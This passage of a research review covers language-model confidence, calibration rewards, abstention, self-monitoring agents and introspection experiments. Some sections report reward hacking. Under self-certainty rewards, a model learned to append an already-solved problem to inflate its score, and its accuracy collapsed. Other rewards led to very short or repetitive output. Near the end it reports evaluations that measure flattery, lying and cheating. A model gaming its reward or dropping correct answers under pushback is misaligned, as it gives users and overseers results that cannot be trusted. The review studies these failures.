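The term p(1 − p) is the self-entropy estimate, the penalty that remains when the stated confidence is accurate. The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
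|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With the ordinary reward, all three would earn 0.6 on average.

The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. If the model's confidence is accurate, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.09. A reward for calibration alone would not have this effect. The model could avoid any penalty by writing an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, while an honest attempt with a 60 per cent chance of success would lose 0.24 on average.

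Cross-entropy loss is also a proper loss, but it doesn't work in this formula because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared penalty, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60 per cent would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper losses can work if they are bounded.

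Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the relevant ones in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The table also includes averages over six other sets of questions, on trivia, maths, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

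| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| The same, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
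| The same, using token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, the new reward improved calibration, whereas ordinary training worsened it. The trained model did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the first one's answers, an approach that requires running two models. The linear probe did poorly, but it used only the final layer, so its result may understate how much information the activations contain.

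Here too, a measure can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On the original task, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers best, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so when it writes the answer down, the tokens have high probabilities whether the answer is right or not.

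The error of 0.03 is very low partly because of how the questions were designed. A model can learn to state low confidence when the text lacks a needed paragraph, which requires checking the text rather than judging its own memory. Trivia questions with no supporting text better test whether a model can judge its memory. They were among the new tasks, where the calibration error still averaged 0.21.

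When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, the same as the separate judge's. The judge was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A version first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty matched the judge's ranking and had a calibration error of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 47.8 per cent.

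Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. On the original task, the model trained with the penalty had a calibration error of 0.03 when it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and 0.09 when the prompt told it to skip the analysis. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Like Kadavath's head, this signal is learned through training, but it is part of the model's own output, so a user can read it without access to the activations. However, a model that states 20 per cent confidence may still give the answer. The confidence penalty also trains the model on its current errors throughout training, so the target changes as the model improves, as it did for the self-models of exploring agents. Damani and colleagues suggest that this, and the use of the same network for both the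 answer and the confidence, may help the signal carry over to new tasks, but they did not test either idea separately.

The researchers tested whether the model's stated confidences were consistent with each other. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences for different answers should add up to at most 1. They sampled many answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The totals were close to 1 on the original task. On unfamiliar tasks they often exceeded 1, though by less than with ordinary training, so the model could still give high confidence to two contradictory answers.

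## Whether the signal changes what the network does

A probe can predict correctness from a language model's activations even if the model never uses that information. To find out whether a signal controls behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and check whether the behaviour changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this when they stopped a model from writing to its unknown-name feature, and refusals dropped sharply. In Haber's exploring agents, the self-model's forecasts were bound to affect behaviour because a fixed rule turned them into actions, but many designs don't guarantee that the signal has any effect.

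### A survival agent with three monitors

Xie (2026) tested such a design in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*. The agent moves along a loop with five food sources, two slower predators and a danger zone that sweeps past at intervals. It can move left, move right or stay. It gains a reward of 1 for food and loses 5 when a predator catches it. Three groups of units carry activations from one step to the next, at fast, medium and slow paces.

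Xie added three modules that read these activations. The first outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 and a weight for how much attention each group should get. It also predicts the activations one step ahead, and its prediction error counts as surprise. The second is a self-model that predicts the activations five steps ahead. The third outputs a "felt duration", which adjusts how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. The agent receives the modules' signals as extra inputs at the next step.

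Xie trained every version from 20 random starting points, in a standard world and in a changing one. In the changing world, predators alternate between fast and slow phases, 30 per cent of the food is poisonous but looks normal, and the observations are noisy. Self-monitoring should help most there. The score is the amount of food eaten divided by the number of deaths:

| Agent | Standard, 10,000 steps | Standard, 50,000 steps | Changing, 10,000 steps | Changing, 50,000 steps |
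|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules added on | 0.75 | 1.34 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Modules added on, random targets | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| No modules | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger groups of units | 0.86 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Modules built into decisions | not tested | 1.56 | 0.84 | 1.08 |

The agent with added-on modules never did significantly better than the agent with none. The modules' signals had become nearly constant. The standard deviation of the confidence output stayed below 0.006 in every run, and in the run that Xie examined most closely, confidence stayed near 0.47 for all 10,000 steps. The attention weights did not shift even around deaths. The felt duration changed the discount factor very little, keeping it between 0.99009 and 0.99027.

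The modules trained successfully, as measured by their own losses. Their prediction errors fell, and the self-model learned that the slow group of units is easier to predict than the fast one. A falling auxiliary loss is therefore not evidence that a signal affects behaviour. Xie's explanation is that the modules compute their outputs from activations the agent already has, so the outputs add no new information and training does not push the agent to use them.

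A more basic problem was that nothing in training compared the confidence output with how well the agent was doing, because the first module's loss covered only its predictions of activations. The output's collapse is therefore little evidence of what would happen to a confidence signal trained on the agent's actual errors.

### The perturbation test

Xie also tested directly whether the policy used the signals. Every 100 steps, the program shifted one signal by 0.5, ran the output layers that choose the action again, and compared the new action probabilities π′ with the original ones π:

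$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi') = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)}$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities stay the same. If the probabilities of moving left, staying and moving right went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.10. For the added-on confidence signal, the average was below 0.00001, roughly the effect of changing one probability from 0.500 to 0.502.

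The test could miss a real influence or overstate one. As Xie describes it, the program re-ran only the final layers, but the added-on signals enter earlier, together with the observation, so the test could have missed an influence that passes through the earlier units. A strong response to a shift of 0.5 also would not prove that the policy uses the signal in practice, because the confidence output normally varied by only a few thousandths. A signal's effect on choices depends on how much it normally varies as well as on how sensitive the policy is to it.

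### Building the signals into decisions

Xie then rebuilt the agent so that its decisions depended on the signals. Training includes a small bonus for varied actions. The new version multiplies this bonus by 1.5 − c, where c is the average confidence, so the agent explores more when confidence is low. The three groups of units now exchange information when surprise is high instead of every ten steps. The layers that choose the action also receive the self-model's forecast of the agent's future activations.

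After 50,000 steps in the changing world, the rebuilt agent scored 1.08 on average and the add-on version scored 0.90. Dividing this difference of 0.18 by the typical spread between runs, 0.29, gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.62. The p-value was 0.06, meaning that if the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 6 per cent of such experiments.

But the agent with no modules scored 1.03, and the rebuilt agent's small lead over it (d = 0.15, p = 0.67) could easily be chance. Another agent with no modules, and about as many weights as the rebuilt one, scored 1.18. The repair may only have undone some harm from the added modules, though that harm is itself uncertain (d = 0.49, p = 0.14). The modules' side tasks compete with the main task for the same units.

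Xie also tested each of the three routes separately. The score was 1.04 with the self-model's forecasts, 0.96 with confidence and 0.94 with surprise. However, the forecasts also double the number of inputs to the layers that choose the action, and Xie did not check whether random inputs would help as much. If confidence stayed near 0.47 in the rebuilt agent, the exploration bonus would always be multiplied by about 1.03, almost the same as having no gate.

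These agents had fewer than 40,000 weights and trained for at most 50,000 steps in simple worlds. In a two-dimensional version, they barely learned to survive, with or without the add-ons. The experiment shows that a network can leave signals about itself unused, but not that larger networks in harder worlds would do the same.

### Asking for help

A designer can avoid the problem by applying a fixed rule to the signal. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that must cross a frozen lake on a grid without falling into holes. At each step, the program runs the trained policy 100 times with randomly chosen units switched off. It estimates ignorance from how much the runs disagree, and noise from the average entropy of the individual runs. If the sum of the two estimates exceeds a threshold, a language model receives a description of the situation and the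 policy's suggested move, and chooses the action instead.

The total is the entropy of the average action probabilities, so the gate can't separate ignorance from noise. If every run gives two routes a probability of 0.5 each, perhaps because they are equally good, the total is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if half the runs put all the probability on one route and half put it all on the other. The program would ask for help in both cases or in neither, although help is probably more useful in the second.

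On maps of the size the policy had trained on, the combined system did no better than the policy alone. The policy reached the goal in 79 per cent of episodes on 8 × 8 maps. Adding a language model with 3 billion parameters reduced this to 71 per cent, and adding the largest model, with 72 billion, left it unchanged. But on transfer tasks, the combined system reached a reward of 0.95 out of 1. Language models alone almost never reached the goal on the test maps, so this success depended on both parts of the system.

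How often the program should ask for advice depends on the language model it asks. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed thresholds above 0.9, which suppressed most of their advice. With the largest model on 7 × 7 maps, the best threshold was 0.12. At that threshold the program consulted the model at nearly every step, so the uncertainty signal had little effect on when it asked.

### Do language models use their own confidence to abstain?

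In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model applies such a gate by itself. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice, corrected for overconfidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution.

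GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent of questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it was right on 30.0 per cent, wrong on 13.4 per cent and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, it made 229 fewer mistakes but also gave 337 fewer correct answers. The change is an improvement only if a mistake does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

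The model's first-round confidence predicted which questions it would decline to answer. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, the availability of related text or the question's wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77 per cent.

To test whether the confidence signal affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of the open model Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining, and subtracted the average for 25 where that preference was weak. They then altered the activations on 500 other questions by adding or subtracting the resulting direction. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0 per cent when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The change was at most 6 per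 cent as large as the activations, far smaller than the changes Ferrando and colleagues made.

The effect is clear, but it is less certain that the direction represents confidence, because the contrast that defined it included the model's tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. Since the model picks the most probable option, that shift is nearly the same as abstaining less.

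*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, reduces this problem. The model first answers and states its confidence, with no mention of abstaining, and later chooses whether to show its answer to a user or withhold it. In Gemma 4, adding a direction taken from the first stage and linked to stated confidence changed these later choices.

Stated confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. Across eight combinations of model and test, its AUROC was higher for the choice than for correctness by a median of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for confidence computed from token probabilities. A model that simply withheld every answer below some confidence level would also show a gap, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice but predicted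 correctness hardly better than chance. A signal can therefore control behaviour while containing little information about errors.

### Thresholds and penalties

A useful form of control would also respond to the cost of a mistake. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a certain confidence, higher thresholds did make it abstain more. But it did not apply the thresholds as instructed. Their fitted model puts the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer and to abstain at roughly

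$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both quantities in per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, this gives about 46, so GPT-4o abstained more than half the time when the instructed threshold was 50, although its confidence was well above it. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the original prompt. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100 per cent.

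Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated the cost instead of the threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model with confidence c should answer only if

$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50 per cent for λ = 1, 91 per cent for λ = 10 and 99 per cent for λ = 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, and explicitly instructing them to base the decision on that confidence made almost no difference.

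Wang and colleagues then had a program apply the formula to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not acted on. But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that refused every question would have scored zero, so the stated confidence was also too high.

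Both sets of results can be right. In Kumaran's experiments, confidence helped determine which questions a model declined, once a prompt had made it willing to decline some. In Wang's experiments, models did not become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes increased. Training may fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single model that uses an accuracy target in the user's prompt to decide when to answer. Earlier attempts had failed to make models distinguish between targets.

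Choices can also reveal more about a model's uncertainty than self-reports do. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) let models either answer a question or delegate it. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, it found that the models' choices usually followed the entropy of their answer probabilities more closely than their stated confidence did.

### Checking and revising

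Low confidence can also prompt a model to seek more information. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about videos. In one example, it sees eight frames containing two mugshots, answers, and reports low confidence. It then requests more frames, finds a third mugshot and corrects its answer.

Training a model to revise can weaken its first answers. Suppose the first answer is right with probability a, and revision fixes a share ρ of wrong answers and spoils a share δ of right ones. The final accuracy is

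$$\rho(1-a) + (1-\delta)a = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a$$

With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, a correct first answer adds only 0.5 to the expected final score. A reward for the final answer therefore does less to train the model to be right at first as its revisions get better. A reward for improvement is worse, because it is higher when the model makes a mistake and then fixes it than when the model is correct throughout.

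### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

A signal can also change a network through training. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The only reward was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal:

$$C = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

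Here T is the number of tokens in a solution, V is the vocabulary, and $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token j at position t. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the formula gives 0 when the probabilities are equal, 0.43 when they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 2.08 when they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The formula does not measure whether the solution is right.

These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after training with different rewards. Training used GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem. In the majority-vote version, a solution earns a reward if it reaches the model's most common answer.

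| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers on mathematics and better on code, although the training contained no code. The reward failed when a frozen copy of the original model scored the solutions. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending an extra, already solved problem, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in Zhao and colleagues' runs when the current model did the scoring, and they concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation.

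Later experiments contradict that conclusion. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with the same reward and an updated scorer. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. In one late solution, a model repeatedly checked a list of divisors but left out 142, which it had computed a few lines earlier. That solution had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the best checkpoint.

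*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level, though Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, with only a small improvement in reasoning. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. As training went on, the models used words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, less often.

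### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapses by "sharpening", which means that training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. They work this out for the majority-vote reward. If a share p of the model's solutions reaches the most common answer, the best policy for one round of training raises that share to

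$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With β = 1, a share of 0.60 would become 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but the direction is the same, and it does not depend on whether the most common answer is correct.

To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. But after training on any one of six problems where the highest reward mostly went to wrong solutions, the model learned to solve two other problems it had failed before. The sharpening formula treats each problem separately, so it doesn't capture this effect.

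On larger datasets, all five rewards that He and colleagues compared eventually failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution favoured very short solutions, because ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority vote and self-certainty failed more slowly. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, although training on small datasets did not collapse.

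*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a calibration reward, 1 − (y − c)², alongside other rewards. This reward does not have that loophole because it compares stated confidence c with the actual outcome y. Calibration rewards can still fail in other ways. In some runs of *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), stated confidence stayed at about 10 per cent while accuracy improved, probably because the model treated a 0-to-100 scale as a 0-to-10 scale.

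Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the reward but made it harder to earn. They sort each solution's tokens by certainty and compare solutions at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. A solution beats another if it is more certain at eight or more levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others it is compared with. They exclude short solutions from the comparison, and problems on which all solutions earn the same reward do not affect training.

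Averaged over 12 tests, the new method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.0 to 39.2 per cent, compared with 34.5 for plain self-certainty and 36.1 for training on correct answers. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B was only 1.5 points. Accuracy on the training problems still fell between the middle and the end of training, but by 4 points, compared with 44 for plain self-certainty.

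## Whether a network knows its errors better than an outside observer

A language model that predicts its own mistakes well may have learned only which questions are hard, which a second model could learn from the same questions. Researchers therefore compare the model's predictions with those of an outside observer, another model given the same questions and answers. If the first model uses information about itself that the observer lacks, its predictions should be more accurate.

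Philosophers call this way of knowing one's own states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without watching their own behaviour. Others have to infer it from evidence such as how long ago that person last ate.

### A definition based on an advantage

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection by this comparison. A system introspects if it can find out about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider has no special knowledge of the situation.

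Comşa and Shanahan had required only that a report be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

Without the limit on computation, an outsider with a copy of a network's weights could run the copy and measure anything inside it, so no network would ever have an advantage. The phrase "special knowledge" is harder to apply because, in most experiments on error prediction, the observer has trained on thousands of the model's graded answers. The model's own predictor has usually trained on the same answers, so the comparison is fair, but it isn't quite the one in the definition.

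### Two predictors and two targets

A model can also lose to an observer that is simply better at predicting. To remove this effect, two models A and B can each predict the errors of both. If $S_{XY}$ is the score of model X when it predicts the errors of model Y, then

$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{AA}-S_{BA}) + (S_{BB}-S_{AB})\big]$$

If A is the better predictor in general, $S_{AA}$ and $S_{AB}$ rise by the same amount and the effect cancels. The effect also cancels if one model's errors are easier to predict.

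Xiao and colleagues ran this design with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model wrote out its answers, and a judge with the answer key graded them. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 graded examples to give the probability that a particular model's answer is right, and tested it on about 3,500 more. In one version the predictor received the question and the answer, and in the other only the question. These are the AUROCs (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking):

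| Predictor | Whose errors | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer visible, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did. Qwen has learned more of the exam material, so it can check an answer against what it has learned. Hiding the answer removed most of that benefit. The formula gives a self-advantage of about +0.01 with the question only and −0.02 with the answer, so neither version shows that a model has a clear advantage in predicting its own errors.

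The comparison that Xiao and colleagues put first is weaker evidence. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 per cent. But Llama answered about 78 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been equally accurate. A high share of correct answers doesn't inflate the AUROCs in this way.

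Training might also have overwritten what the models knew about themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore had five smaller models predict their own and each other's errors without any training. Averaging their results gives an AUROC of 0.685 when models predict themselves and 0.694 when they predict others. Each model appears equally often as predictor and as target in both averages, so differences in general ability cancel here too. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models, and it predicted each of the other four better than it predicted itself.

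### Shared difficulty

If models tend to get the same questions wrong, one model's record should help predict another's errors. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. This copy predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record.

Some of that gain may come from having eight times as many examples from which the predictor can learn to judge answers. But training on all eight records improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points even when the predictor saw only the questions, so the models must share some weaknesses.

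Shared difficulty can also hide a real difference between a model and an observer. Suppose that a model and a peer are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, and that only one of them is right on the other 20. An observer has perfect information about when the peer will be right and none about the model. The model itself predicts its own correctness properly four times in five, whatever the question. These are the numbers of correct predictions about the model:

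| Predictor | 80 questions where the models agree | 20 where they disagree | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The model itself | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The totals are equal, although only one of the two predictors has any information about this particular model.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues found that real models agree about this on roughly 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. They studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and later added Qwen-3-32B. For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict whether its answer would be right. One probe used the target's own activations at the end of the question, while the others used a different model's activations on the same question. All the probes were trained on the same labels, which recorded whether the target's answers were right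 or wrong.

They trained every probe on all kinds of questions and tested it on those that either the target or the other model answered correctly, but not both. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains competition problems. The models did not see HotpotQA's supporting documents.

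| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Only Gemma had an advantage when all questions were combined, but every model had one on factual disagreements, where all eight differences were statistically significant. Results on a third factual dataset, Mintaka, were weaker and less consistent once Qwen-3-32B was among the observers.

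The advantage is real but small. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the gap between the best outside score and 1, which lets us calculate the scores. On the factual disagreements in the table, the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57, so they beat the observers on questions where neither predicted well.

Testing on questions where the two models disagree also puts the observer at a disadvantage. On these questions, any sign that the peer will be right is a sign that the target will be wrong, but the observer's probe learned from the full set to treat it as a sign that the target will be right. The measured gap therefore combines what the target's activations reveal about the target with what the peer's activations reveal about the peer. The gap is still evidence that activations carry information specific to one model, because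 the probes would tie if activations reflected only shared difficulty and reflected it equally well. But it probably overstates how much more a model's own activations reveal about it than another model's do.

The advantage emerges at the depths where other researchers have found models retrieving facts, which fits an explanation based on memory. It was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept 54 to 75 per cent of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of the signal therefore comes from familiarity with the people and things in the question, which differs between models because their training data differ.

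For mathematics, the observers matched or beat the model's own probe. On GSM1K, a set of school problems, they beat it by 0.09 or more at the best layers for three of the four models, although each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's structure determines its difficulty and that any model can detect that structure.

Timing may be another reason. The probes read the activations at the end of the question, when a model may already have recalled a fact, but a mathematical solution can still go wrong hundreds of tokens later. Information specific to the model might appear while it works on the problem, and these probes would miss it. Such information did appear in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* for two attempts at the same question.

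### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues tested their definition on a quantity that has nothing to do with errors. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how randomly the program picks among them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the program picks the higher-scoring one 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. Comşa and Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly reported whether its temperature was high or low.

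Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting, so their answers evidently depended on the style of the text.

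In a second experiment, each model also judged the temperature used to generate the other models' sentences, given the same prompt and sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

This negative result is less informative than it looks because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores. The setting never enters the network, and the generated text is the only evidence of it, so privileged access would have been surprising. *Language Models Fail to Introspect about Their Knowledge of Language*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested something the network does compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences.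 A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A quantity measured inside a network may also be easy to guess from outside. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment on models that had memorised one answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and then read text claiming another, such as Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly the memorised answer showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model predict the group after seeing 30 examples. Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent.

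Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numerical codes of just two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, before any layer had processed them. It scored 50 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma. The comparison was uneven, because the classifier had about 450 training examples, far more than the models' prompts contained. But the result shows that success on such a task does not require access to activations.

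### Predicting habits from a record

Other experiments test whether models can predict their own behaviour more generally, not just their errors. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute about this. Binder and others found that models trained to predict what they themselves would do in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained to predict them. Song and others replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and found that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explains.

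If that is right, a fair comparison needs an observer that closely resembles the target. The observers in the probing experiment came mostly from other model families, so a near-copy of the target might close some of the gap on factual questions. Differences between observer and target cannot explain why the two tied in the study by Xiao and colleagues, because such differences would have favoured self-prediction.

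*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest test of self-prediction. It covers nine models, three of them frontier models run both with and without reasoning, and nine evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the flattery evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions.

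| Information given | Model asked about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record on other conditions | 0.19 | not reported | 0.28 (analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |

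The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, received the model's name and the same record as the model itself. Its lead was about 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude Sonnet 4 may have led because it reads records better than some of the smaller models, but the models also predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

The 0.35 in the last row exaggerates the observers' advantage because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes random errors that a single model's answer still contains. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

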